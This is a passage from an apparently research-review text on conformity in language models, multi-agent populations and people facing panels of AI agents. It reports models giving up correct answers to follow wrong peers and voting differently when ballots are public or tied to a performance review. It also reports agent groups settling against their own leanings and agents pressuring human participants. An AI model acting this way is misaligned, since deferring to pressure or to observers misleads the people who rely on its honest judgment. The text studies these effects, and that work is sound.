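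Changing answers more often is not always worse. In another experiment, five copies of the model answered difficult MMLU-Pro questions, then revised their answers once after seeing the others'. In one condition, the prompt described the peers as having graduate degrees, gave their reasons and put the disagreeing answers first. In another, the prompt described them as having high school diplomas, gave no reasons and put the agreeing answers first.

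| | Graduates with reasons | High school diplomas, no reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed | 63% | 36% |
| All five agreed | 54% | 69% |
| All five agreed and were right | 29% | 16% |

When the five copies agreed, they were therefore right about 54% of the time in the first condition and 23% in the second, where they agreed more often. Because the conditions differed in three ways, the experiment cannot isolate the cause, but the reasons are the most likely one. Asking the copies to reason step by step, without showing them any peers' answers, had already raised the share of unanimous right answers from 4% to 23%.

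### Public and secret votes

Deutsch and Gerard put students behind partitions to reduce the social pressure on them. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tried to do the same by changing one sentence in a prompt. The prompt described a meeting of 20 people voting on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. It gave the model a private preference for one fruit and told it that several other members preferred the alternative. In one version everyone would see each member's vote, and in another the ballot was secret. Neither fruit is the right answer and the others' opinions are the same in both versions, so Bito and colleagues attribute any difference in votes to normative influence.

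With four peers, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 70B all followed the others more often when the vote was public. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a public vote, but it conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. Llama 3.1 8B did not respond to any of the changes. For comparison, the researchers also told the models that the others had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting. This gave the models a reason to think the others knew more, and five of the six conformed more.

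In a narrow sense, conformity is "normative" here if a model's vote depends on who will see it even when the evidence stays the same. The experiment supports normative conformity in this sense for most of the models, and Bellina and colleagues also found that most of their vision models followed a wrong majority more often when answers were public. A model may just be imitating what a person would plausibly do in such a meeting, because its training text describes many such people. The private preference was also given to the model in the prompt, whereas Asch's students could see the lines for themselves.

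Bito and colleagues looked for separate mechanisms inside Llama 3.1 70B. They measured how the model's internal activity changed when a vote became public and when the peers became better informed. In roughly the first 25 layers, the two changes pointed in different directions. But one change came from a sentence about ballots and the other from a sentence about wall colours, and different sentences would probably produce different activity anyway. The researchers describe this analysis as unfinished.

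The narrow meaning is enough for the hiring committee. An agent whose vote appears under its name may vote differently from one that votes in secret, whatever the reason.

### AI peers and human peers

Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about whom models follow. Soffer and colleagues told each of twelve models that it was an AI assistant in a study with other AI assistants and with humans. The models gave in to seven wrong peers 13.3% of the time when the peers had no labels, 17.4% when they were labeled "AI assistants", and 11.8% when they were labeled "human participants". Only the rise for AI peers was statistically significant.

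Meaningless labels had an even larger effect. Models assigned to "Group Blue" gave in to peers from their own group 16.4% of the time, but to peers from "Group Green" only 4.2% of the time. Soffer and colleagues also found that when one human gave the right answer against a wrong AI majority, the models sided with the majority more often than when no human spoke. This increase was smaller for the human/AI label than for the other two kinds of label they tested.

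Bajaj and Tiganj told four language models how friends, domain experts or other language models had answered the same yes-or-no question. Without any peers, the models got 10% to 12% of the questions wrong on BoolQ, a reading test. Their error rate rose to 16.0% when they were told that nine other language models had given the wrong answer, and to 36.5% when they were told that nine experts had.

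Friends, however, had about as much influence as language models. Bajaj and Tiganj then showed the tested models opposite answers from one human and one other language model. When the human was an expert, 81% to 95% of the tested models' changes of answer were to the human's answer, depending on the task. When the human was a friend, only 28% to 40% were, so most changes were to the other language model's answer.

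The two studies therefore mostly agree, since both suggest that models follow a human without credentials no more than they follow an AI, and perhaps less. The large preference for humans in Bajaj and Tiganj's study depends on the word "expert", which Soffer and colleagues did not test. Soffer and colleagues did find that a credential can matter more than a group label. Models gave in to wrong peers 19.6% of the time when the prompt described the peers as "safety-aligned" and 6.2% when it described them as not safety-aligned.

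Two other studies compared similar labels:

| Study | Models | Whom the models followed |
|---|---|---|
| Soffer and colleagues | Twelve models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families | AI assistants more than unlabelled peers; human participants about the same as unlabelled peers |
| Bajaj and Tiganj | Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek V3.1 | Human experts most; friends about as much as language models |
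| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-4o, o4-mini, Mistral Small 3.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B | Human and AI advisers equally |
| Bellina and colleagues | Vision models from the Qwen, Gemma, Ovis and Mistral families | Scientists, judges and police officers more than unlabelled peers; chatbots and children less |

Zhong and colleagues stated the same accuracy for human and AI advisers, so the models did not have to infer reliability from the label. The low influence of chatbots in Bellina and colleagues' tests is harder to reconcile with Soffer and colleagues' result. "Chatbot" may suggest a weak system, while "AI assistants like you" suggests an equal. An experiment could test this by comparing human experts, AI experts and ordinary members of each group, but none of the four studies did so.

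### Reasoning and newer models

Most of these results come from models that predate current reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Many of the tests also allowed only an answer, with no explanation. When Soffer and colleagues told the same twelve models to explain their reasoning first, conformity to wrong answers from unlabelled peers fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, and labelling the peers as AI or human no longer had a significant effect.

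Reasoning does not remove the problem, however. All nine of Zhong and colleagues' models reasoned step by step and still gave too much weight to the legal advisers. Ko and colleagues found a reasoning model similarly susceptible when it made the decision. According to Soffer and colleagues, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) found that reasoning also made models less likely to accept the majority's answer, even when that answer was correct.

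GPT-5.1 is the newest model named in any of these tests. It showed resistance to a public ballot and sensitivity to a performance review on a single question about fruit, so these results are weak evidence of how the models that have replaced it would behave.

### Tallies and real discussions

A more basic objection is that these tests contain no group. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) checks 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models against six requirements. Two of these are that agents should interact with each other instead of reading statistics the researcher has prepared, and that they should not be able to recognise the experiment. When the researchers gave the instructions from conformity studies to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the models identified the studies' purpose about 84% of the time.

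The researchers also repeated Cho and colleagues' experiment as a round-table discussion, in which the tested agent had to infer the others' views from what they said. The agent changed its answer less often, and in some configurations the herding disappeared. They conclude that the original result was probably an artefact of the method.

Their figures support a weaker claim. The odds of a flip were 1.54 times as high in the original design as in the discussion. If a model changed 48% of its answers in the original design, that ratio would imply about 37% in the discussion, which is clearly lower but still a lot. The discussion may also have made it harder to tell what the majority thought. If so, the model may have flipped less for that reason, and it might still follow a clear majority just as readily.

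*The PIMMUR Principles* criticizes claims that such simulations resemble human society. Its criticism applies less to claims about how agents behave when software gives them a tally, because many real systems would do that. If the hiring committee's software tells an agent that two members have voted for the external candidate, the agent's situation is very close to the one in Cho and colleagues' test.

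The objection is more serious for Bito and colleagues. A model that recognises a conformity experiment may give the textbook result, and a prompt that mentions public ballots and performance reviews makes the purpose easy to guess. Recognition could also lead a model to make a show of independence. A test would be more convincing if the votes were part of an ordinary task and nothing indicated to the agent that conformity was being studied.

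## Simulations of whole populations of language model agents

In the tests of single models, the researcher writes the peers' answers, and no other agent reads the tested model's reply. In a running system, the reply joins the record that the next agent reads. Later agents can then adopt an early mistake, or outvote it if enough of them still judge for themselves. Researchers can't tell which will happen from a single model's flip rate, so they also simulate whole populations, usually with many copies of one model.

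### Music Lab with agents

Hashemi and colleagues ran their version of Music Lab with 13 models. Each agent received a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite genres. It saw the titles of 48 songs, picked four, read their lyrics without any audio, and decided whether to recommend each one. The researchers generated new songs so that neither the songs nor information about their popularity could have been in any model's training data.

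Each model populated 17 separate worlds. In one world, 1,440 agents saw no recommendation counts. In eight worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw how many recommendations every song had so far, with the titles in random order (weak influence). In another eight worlds of the same size, agents saw the counts with the titles sorted by them (strong influence). Agents acted one at a time, and each recommendation raised the song's count before the next agent's turn. The experiment used 168,480 agents in all.

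Both main measures start from p_w(i), which is song i's share of all recommendations in world w. The first, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares a world that has counts with the independent world that has none:

D_w = Σ p_w(i) × log(p_w(i) / p_ind(i))

The sum runs over all 48 songs. It is 0 if the shares match, and it grows as recommendations pile up on songs that few agents recommended when choosing alone. The researchers added half a recommendation to every count to avoid dividing by zero. The second measure is Music Lab's unpredictability:

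U = average of |p_j(i) − p_k(i)| over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs

If a population always drifted to the same unpopular songs, D would be high and U would be low. If early accidents determined which songs won, both would be high.

Every model diverged from its own independent choices under both kinds of influence. With strong influence, this divergence, D, averaged 1.19 across the models. By comparison, D would be about 1.1 (using natural logarithms) if choices spread equally over 48 songs narrowed to an equal spread over 16. U, the typical difference in a song's share between two worlds running on the same model, averaged 0.024, compared with 0.003 without counts. That difference is larger than the average song's share, which is 1/48, or 0.021.

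The first few agents had a lasting effect. The researchers correlated the shares among the first 30 agents in each world with the shares among later agents, and each world's final shares with those in the world without counts. The table gives some of these correlations for strong influence, with the original human data in the first row.

| Population | Final shares and independent shares | First 30 and later choosers |
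|---|---|---|
| People | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 1.00 |

In the Gemma 3 4B worlds, the first 30 agents in effect chose the chart for the remaining 690, and that chart was largely unrelated to what the same model recommended when it saw no counts.

### Reasoning models and people

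Five of the 13 models were reasoning models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano. The other eight diverged 2.4 times as far on average with weak influence and 3.2 times as far with strong influence, and were nearly twice as unpredictable. Reasoning itself may not be the cause, because the reasoning models also scored much higher on a general index of capability (32.0 against 11.4 on average), and the researchers did not run any model both with and without reasoning. Across all 13, divergence under strong influence fell as the capability score rose (rank correlation −0.85). Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to be less susceptible on simple tasks like this one, but not necessarily on harder tasks or when agents can argue with each other.

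The agents' mean divergence was about nine times that of the people in Music Lab with weak influence and four times with strong influence. Models without reasoning were more than twice as unpredictable as people in both conditions. Reasoning models were slightly more unpredictable than people on average, but three of them (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly less unpredictable than people when the list was sorted.

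Hashemi and colleagues warn that these figures come from different tasks. The people listened to music, decided how many songs to try and downloaded the ones they wanted. The agents read lyrics, had to pick exactly four songs and made recommendations. When influence was weak, people also saw the songs in a grid, while agents saw a list. The researchers therefore treat the human data as a rough benchmark and say that only a matched experiment with people could rule out these differences as the explanation. The lack of audio seems especially important, because an agent that has only read the lyrics has less evidence of its own than someone who has heard the song, and so has more reason to look at the counts.

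Another difference, however, probably made people look more responsive to popularity than they were. Even when the order was random, people strongly favoured songs near the top of the list, whereas most models picked almost evenly from all positions. Some of the human herding in the sorted list therefore probably came from a habit of starting at the top.

The researchers also tested for self-correction by splitting each world's recommendations into two halves and checking whether the second half's ranking was closer to the independent ranking. Among people, it was closer in 15 of 16 worlds, and the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 with weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 with strong influence. Among agents, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change was about zero with strong influence.

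A change of zero is worrying for a population that started far from its independent ranking, like Gemma 3 4B's, but less so for GPT-5's, where the popular songs were mostly ones GPT-5 also recommended without counts. The researchers add that longer runs might still show correction.

The pattern persisted in two other checks. Making text generation less random did not reduce divergence in the models without reasoning. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of 4 cut average divergence from 1.19 to 0.75, but unpredictability fell only from 0.024 to 0.020.

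### Consensus without a reason to agree

Each Music Lab agent acts once, and its recommendation stays in the count permanently. In other simulations, agents can change their choices. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) assigned each agent one of two equally good options. Their program then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it the other agents' current options and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory and were not instructed to agree.

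The lead of option A over option B is m = (number for A − number for B) / total. It runs from −1, when everyone picks B, to 1, when everyone picks A. For nine of ten models, one formula gave a good fit for the chance that an agent picks A:

P(A) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × m)]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β is what the researchers call the majority force. If β is 0, the agent chooses between the two options with equal probability. If β is large, the agent almost always joins the majority. Physicists use the same formula for the atoms in a magnet, which tend to line up with one another.

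A group settles on one option quickly only if β exceeds about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β fell as the group grew, so agreement became very unlikely above a certain size. That limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", but not that the agents can work together on complex tasks.

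### A worked tipping point

Most real choices are not between meaningless options. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran the same procedure with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from "cats" and "dogs" to "gun control" and "gun rights". They added a second number, h, for the model's own leaning, which is positive if it leans towards A:

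P(A) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × (m + h))]

Suppose that β is 2 and h is 0.1, so agents lean slightly towards A and follow majorities fairly strongly. The formula then gives these chances:

| Agents who currently favour A | Chance that the next agent picks A |
|---|---|
| 70% | 88% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 10% | 6% |

From an even split, the next agent is more likely to pick A than B, so support for A grows until nearly everyone favours it. The tipping point is 40% support for A, where the chance of picking A equals its current share and the group has no tendency to move either way. Below that, each update tends to lower A's share further, and the group settles with about 96% in favour of B, even though every agent leans towards A.

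A group of 50 such agents who nearly all favour A can keep its majority for A if 14 newcomers who always answer B join, but 15 newcomers shift the group to B. If the newcomers then leave, about 48 of the 50 agents still favour B, because each of them sees a list full of B. Only six newcomers who always answer A would be needed to bring the group back, since the agents themselves lean towards A. These numbers are calculated from the formula and ignore chance, which can tip a small group sooner.

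De Marzo and colleagues had 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B choose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". On their own, the agents settled on the first. When the researchers added 35 stubborn agents that always chose the second, the group switched to it and kept it after the stubborn agents were removed. When the options were renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect, because the model's leaning towards renewables was too strong.

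The formula implies that a group can get stuck against its own leaning only if β is above 1 and h is small enough. When β is 2, for instance, h must be below about 0.27. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met this condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. In 20 randomly chosen pairs per model, the condition correctly separated the groups that stayed stuck from those that recovered.

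The word "misalignment" in the title is stronger than the finding. It means that a group holds the opposite of the opinion it would have chosen from an even start, which is harmless when the choice is between cats and dogs. The agents also had very little information, since the prompt contained only other agents' opinions and a request to pick one. Rewording the prompt moved some pairs into or out of the range where groups can get stuck.

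De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models follow the majority more, whereas in the Music Lab simulation the more capable models followed it less. One likely reason is that De Marzo and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum wherever a model offered it. The tasks also differ, since a model that reads better will follow a list of opinions more closely when it has nothing else to read, but can make more use of lyrics when they are included. Even in Music Lab, size alone did not make the Gemma models conform less, as the final shares of the 27B version were further from its independent choices than those of the 12B version.

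### Conventions and committed minorities

In both kinds of simulation, agents see a summary of the whole population. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), each agent saw only its own last few encounters. The program repeatedly paired two of 24 agents and asked each to name a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. The prompt did not mention a wider population.

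All four models tested still reached a single shared letter, three of them within about 15 rounds. Agreement is less surprising here than in Music Lab, because the agents earned points for agreeing.

With only Q and M to choose from, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history picked M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance. By its third encounter, it picked M 56.3% of the time. This bias toward M came from the way the model reacted to its history. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next in 85% of cases. With the letters swapped, it chose Q in only 45%. A test that asked the model for a letter once, with no history, would not have detected the bias.

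Ashery and colleagues then let populations settle on one letter and added committed agents, which always played the other. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B to 67% for Llama 2 70B. These two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 populations were twice as large and their agents remembered three encounters instead of five. The share needed was higher when the population tended to favour the established letter. Experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%.

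### Group size

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, extended this game to much larger groups. They tabulated a model's probability of choosing each word in a socially loaded pair, such as "her" and "his", after every possible history of up to five encounters. They then ran the simulations from those tables instead of querying the model at every step, and checked that the results matched runs that queried it directly.

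In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen or reverse a model's initial leaning, or create one where there was none. Single Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". All four models had nearly the same initial leaning between "her" and "his", yet Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents had to settle on "White" or "African", groups of three chose "African" 60% of the time, groups of ten 72%, groups of 100 98% and groups of 1,000 always. A few chance matches at the start can decide the result in a small group, but chance averages out in a large one, so the result depends on how the model reacts to its history. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the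 words.

The test for imitation that Music Lab introduced checks whether parallel worlds drift apart. However, large populations in the naming game all reach the same outcome, even though their agents adjust to one another at every step. Similar outcomes therefore do not show that agents chose independently if all the groups run on one model. Hashemi and colleagues' worlds of 720 agents still drifted apart, perhaps because their counts permanently preserved the first choices, while agents in the naming game remember only their last five encounters.

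Group decisions also depend on which agents can see one another. Hashemi and colleagues cite *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026), in which seven agents judged misinformation. Groups with more connections between agents agreed faster but were more likely to agree confidently on the wrong answer.

### A market with fewer cascades

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) had language models act as traders in a well-known laboratory market. The agents relied mainly on their own information and herded less than people do.

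In this market, traders take turns to buy, sell or do nothing. The asset is worth either 0 or 100, and each trader has a private signal about which. After every trade, the price moves to reflect what the trade revealed. Suppose signals are right 70% of the time and the price starts at 50. The first trader has a good signal, values the asset at 70 and buys, so the price rises to 70. If the second trader has a bad signal, the two signals cancel out, so she values the asset at 50 and sells. If her signal is good, she values the asset at about 84 and buys. Either way, she acts on her own signal and reveals it to everyone else.

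In Banerjee's example, a crowded restaurant costs no more than an empty one, so diners pay nothing extra to follow the crowd. In the market, the price already reflects what earlier traders knew, so anyone who copies them pays for that information without gaining from it. Copying is therefore a mistake in this version of the market, and the agents made it less often than people did. Hansen and Lee also report that agents can herd when herding is profitable and their instructions are to maximise profit.

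The market and Music Lab results are compatible because the agents faced different tasks. The trading agents had a private signal of known accuracy, a price that reflected the crowd's trades and a clear goal, while the Music Lab agents had lyrics and a popularity count, and there was no right answer. Training data that described such experiments and gave the textbook answer may also have helped the trading agents.

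A simulation based on real share prices also found little herding. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave half of their 32 trading agents a personality inclined to follow the majority's trading style. This personality had a statistically significant effect in only one of four models, and four tests would produce at least one such result by chance nearly one time in five.

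### From one model to mixed groups

Nearly all these populations consist of copies of one model, so every agent has the same leaning and reacts to others in the same way. Hashemi and colleagues leave populations that mix models, or agents and people, to future work. Mixing models might help less than it seems, because most pairs of models that De Marzo and colleagues tested tended to lean the same way on the same opinions, especially if they came from the same family.

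The group-size results suggest that in a hiring committee of six, the order of the first few votes could decide the outcome. On an online platform with thousands of agents, the model's own tendencies may matter more, and rerunning the process would produce the same answer.

People might steady such a population, because a person who never changes her opinion has the same effect in the formula as a stubborn agent. In the worked case, six people who never gave up on A could bring 50 agents stuck on B back to A. This assumes that the people do not waver, that the agents give a person's opinion the same weight as another agent's, and that everyone speaks equally often. The last assumption matters because, as De Marzo and colleagues point out, an agent responds to the opinions it sees, not to the number of participants behind them. If each of the 50 agents posted its view ten times and each person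 posted once, it would take 55 people instead of six.

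## Experiments in which one person faces several AI agents

A few people can steady a population of agents only if they do not give in to the agents themselves. Researchers have tested how well people resist pressure to conform by placing one person among several artificial advisers or discussion partners. Some early experiments repeated Asch's conformity experiments with robots.

### Robots in Asch's experiment

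*Asch Meets HRI* (Bernotat, Jirak and colleagues, 2023) summarises several of these experiments, and their results conflict. Brandstetter and colleagues found that people conformed to a group of other people but not to a group of small humanoid robots. Vollmer and colleagues found the same for adults, but children aged seven to nine conformed to the robots. Salomons and colleagues found that people readily followed three robots but stopped once the robots lost credibility.

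The choice of task probably explains much of the conflict between these results. Salomons and colleagues used a version of the picture game Dixit with no objectively right answer, so a robot's choice could seem like a useful hint. When people judge which line is longer, they can see the answer themselves, so they learn nothing from a robot and risk little by contradicting it.

This can't be the whole explanation, though. Elson and colleagues gave 119 volunteers Asch's line-judgment task in a simulated video call with seven robots, and nearly half conformed, compared with about three quarters of Asch's students. Qin and colleagues found that even a single robot could sway adults. Vollmer and colleagues had only 20 people in each condition, so their study may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

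### Panels of one, three and five advisers

People usually ask for advice when they can't simply see the answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studied this situation with 348 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each participant judged 50 cases of one of three kinds: whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. Participants first gave their own answer, then read the AI advisers' predictions and reasons one adviser at a time, and answered again.

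The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that reach a prediction by checking a series of conditions, rather than language models. Tsuchiya and Baba picked trees that were each right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases (70%) but differed in which ones they got wrong. GPT-4o then turned the three factors that mattered most to each prediction into a short explanation. Copies of one language model would probably disagree less often than these trees did.

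The first part of the experiment gave 260 people one, three or five advisers. Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time on average. With three advisers instead of one, final accuracy was 73.7% rather than 70.6% on the income task, and median accuracy was 68% rather than 64% on the dating task. Both differences were statistically significant, but the number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task. Accuracy with five advisers was not significantly higher than with one on any task.

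Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that small panels help and larger ones add nothing. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. Each group had only 26 to 32 people, and the advantage of five advisers over one on the dating task narrowly missed significance (p = 0.064), so five advisers may help about as much as three. Even so, people got less from the panels than they might have. If the trees had made independent errors, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. The real majorities were probably less accurate, because all the trees came from the same 500 training cases.

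### Unanimous panels and single dissenters

The number of advisers had little effect on how often people followed the majority, but how the advisers split had a large effect. The table shows how often participants who initially disagreed with the majority switched to its answer.

| Advisers for and against | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 2–1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
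| 5–0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Unanimity helped when the panel was right. On the income task, participants who had started with the wrong answer corrected it 90% of the time when all three advisers were right, but 46% when two were. Unanimous panels also caused the most overreliance. When all three advisers were wrong, participants who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time on the income task, 42% on the reoffending task and 32% on the dating task. When only two were wrong, they kept it 60%, 75% and 65% of the time.

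With five advisers, one dissenter significantly reduced switching, by about two fifths on the reoffending task and about one third on the dating task. The reduction on the income task was not significant. In Asch's experiments, one truthful partner cut errors by three quarters.

A participant who reasons well should switch somewhat less often when one adviser disagrees. Suppose five advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently. The odds that the majority is right are then about 69 to 1 after a 5–0 vote, about 13 to 1 after a 4–1 vote, and 2.3 to 1 after a 3–2 vote. A participant who switches less often may therefore feel less pressure, or may have noticed that the evidence is weaker.

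Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing minority views to limit overreliance, but their results don't establish that one dissenter in a panel of five has this effect. When the majority was wrong, the share of participants who kept their own correct answer was higher with a single dissenter than with a unanimous panel on the income task (51% versus 20%) and the dating task (62% versus 44%), but lower on the reoffending task (50% versus 58%). None of these differences was statistically significant, partly because unanimous panels of five were rarely wrong.

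The dissenter also made people less willing to accept good advice. On the reoffending task, participants whose first answer was wrong switched to a correct majority 68% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 35% of the time when one adviser disagreed. However, the researchers did not assign the splits. The trees disagreed more on some cases, which were probably harder for people too.

A 3–2 split was the least useful kind of advice. Participants' accuracy did not improve significantly on any task, and their confidence fell significantly on two of the three. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, but a near-even vote contains so little information that it would have helped little even if participants had understood it perfectly.

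In the second part of the experiment, 88 new participants saw three advisers with photographs of faces, human names and a conversational tone. Their accuracy and reliance on the advice did not differ significantly from those of earlier participants who saw three plain advisers. People in the income task felt more in charge of their decisions with the humanlike advisers, and people in the dating task found these advisers more useful. These comparisons are a little weaker than the others because the researchers recruited the two groups separately.

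### Discussions with several agents

In Tsuchiya and Baba's panels, each extra adviser gave extra reasons. Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, gave every participant the same set of arguments, which a single agent presented alone and larger groups presented in turns. They had 94 people chat with one, three or five agents about whether self-driving cars should be allowed on roads and whether violent video games make young people violent. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other. Participants knew they were talking to AI.

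When three agents disagreed with a participant, the participant's opinion moved an average of 0.51 points towards theirs on a six-point scale. With one agent, opinions moved 0.16 points away from the agent's. Five agents did not produce a significantly larger shift than one. Song and colleagues suggest that five unanimous opponents felt pushy and provoked resistance.

When the agents agreed with the participants, the participants' views became more extreme by 0.58 points with five agents and by 0.13 points with three. Neither result differed significantly from the 0.25 points with one agent. There is no obvious reason why three supporters would strengthen an opinion less than one, and each group had only about 30 people, so some of this pattern may be chance.

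Participants reported more pressure to agree when there were more agents. On a seven-point scale, their average rating rose from 3.1 with one agent to 3.8 with five when the topic was self-driving cars, and from 2.9 to 3.7 when it was video games. In written answers, one person in the single-agent group mentioned pressure, compared with four in the three-agent group and six in the five-agent group. One participant compared the five agents to a "high school clique".

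Part of this pressure came from how the chat was run. A host agent pointed out that the others all agreed, and two participants cited this remark when describing feeling left out. Participants in the five-agent group were also about seven years younger on average than the rest, and younger people in that group tended to report more pressure.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, varied how the agents' positions developed. Each of 127 participants in the UK and the US discussed two statements with three GPT-4o agents. One statement was a matter of fact, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and the other was a matter of preference, such as whether customers must always tip in restaurants. Participants recorded their opinion on a scale from −50 to 50 before the discussion and after each of its four rounds.

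In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In the minority condition, one agent opposed her and two supported her. The third condition began like the minority condition, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth, so that all three agents then opposed her.

On factual statements, participants' opinions moved more with a steady majority than with a growing minority after every round, and more than with a steady minority after the last two rounds. On matters of preference, the three conditions did not differ.

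These differences measure how far opinions moved in either direction, so someone who became more convinced of her original answer counts the same as someone who gave in. When Lee and Lee took direction into account, they found no reliable difference between the conditions within either type of statement. Their result shows that a united opposition shifts people's opinions on factual questions, but it is weaker evidence that those opinions move toward the opposition's view.

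Confidence followed a different pattern. A companion paper, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), reports that on factual statements, after the second and third rounds, a steady majority raised people's confidence more than a steady minority did. By the end, the growing minority had also raised confidence more than the steady minority had. Lee and Lee suggest that people treated the spread of an opinion as accumulating evidence.

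When an agent switched sides without explanation, however, some participants suspected that someone had orchestrated the discussion. Others dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men" and thought the lone opponent was more independent.

### Watching an agent change its mind

An agent that changes sides can also influence people by example. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), 480 people discussed healthy eating with an agent that tried to improve their habits. In three of the four conditions, a second agent called Yuu took part as another target of persuasion and was sceptical at first. In two of these, Yuu accepted the advice in the third of five turns, and in one of the two it had first chatted with the participant about everyday habits. In the third, Yuu had the same kind of chat but never accepted the advice. In the fourth condition, participants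 talked to the persuading agent alone.

Participants' acceptance rose sharply in the same turn that Yuu gave in. But it rose from a low starting point, because Yuu's doubts in the first turns had kept it below that of people who talked to the persuader alone. Participants also rated their acceptance afterwards, while rereading the conversation, so their memory of Yuu's change of mind may have influenced how they rated their own.

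The researchers measured attitude change on a five-point scale by comparing how participants said they ate before the conversation with how they said they wanted to eat after it. Among people who had chatted with Yuu beforehand, attitudes improved by 0.63 points more if Yuu later gave in than if it held out. When Yuu gave in without a prior chat, attitudes improved by 0.43 points less than when it gave in after one.

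The evidence that a sceptical agent reduces attitude change is stronger than the evidence that a persuaded agent increases it, although the title suggests the latter effect. An unpersuaded Yuu significantly reduced the change in attitude, by 0.36 points compared with having no second agent. A persuaded Yuu did not significantly increase it, with or without the chat, and without the chat the average change was slightly smaller than with no second agent. A single AI dissenter can therefore weaken another agent's influence, even when that agent is giving sensible advice about meals.

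### Evidence, pressure or neither

When agents agree, people could follow them because they take the agreement as evidence, because they feel pressure, or because of what the agents say, regardless of how many say it.

Most of the findings favour the first explanation when a question has a right answer. Lee and Lee found that a united majority made a difference on factual statements but not on preferences. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants relied most on advice about income, the task on which they also tended to rate the AI as most intelligent. One participant wrote that after repeated disagreement "the majority seemed more correct". Others mentioned pressure, but average ratings of it were only 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. People who felt more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of the nine groups with plain advisers.

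Song and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about their discussions. Extra agents increased normative influence but not informational influence. They suggest, but did not test, that people took the agents' agreement as repetition by one underlying system. One of their questions about informational influence asked whether the agents' opinion had influenced the participant's decision, and someone who had given in to pressure could also have said yes.

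The pressure that Song and colleagues measured also did not consistently correspond to changes of opinion. Five agents created more pressure than one on both topics but did not shift opinions significantly more on either. Three agents shifted opinions more than one agent did on whether video games cause violence, but not on self-driving cars. The video game question is largely factual, so this result may fit Lee and Lee's better than it first appears. On this evidence, several agents can make a person feel more pressure than one agent does, but it is unclear whether that pressure changes the person's opinion.

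The third explanation is hardest to rule out for Tsuchiya and Baba's panels, because three advisers could mention relevant facts that a single adviser had left out. It can't explain the difference between one and three agents in Song and colleagues' discussions, because the arguments were the same in both conditions.

### Agreement among copies of one model

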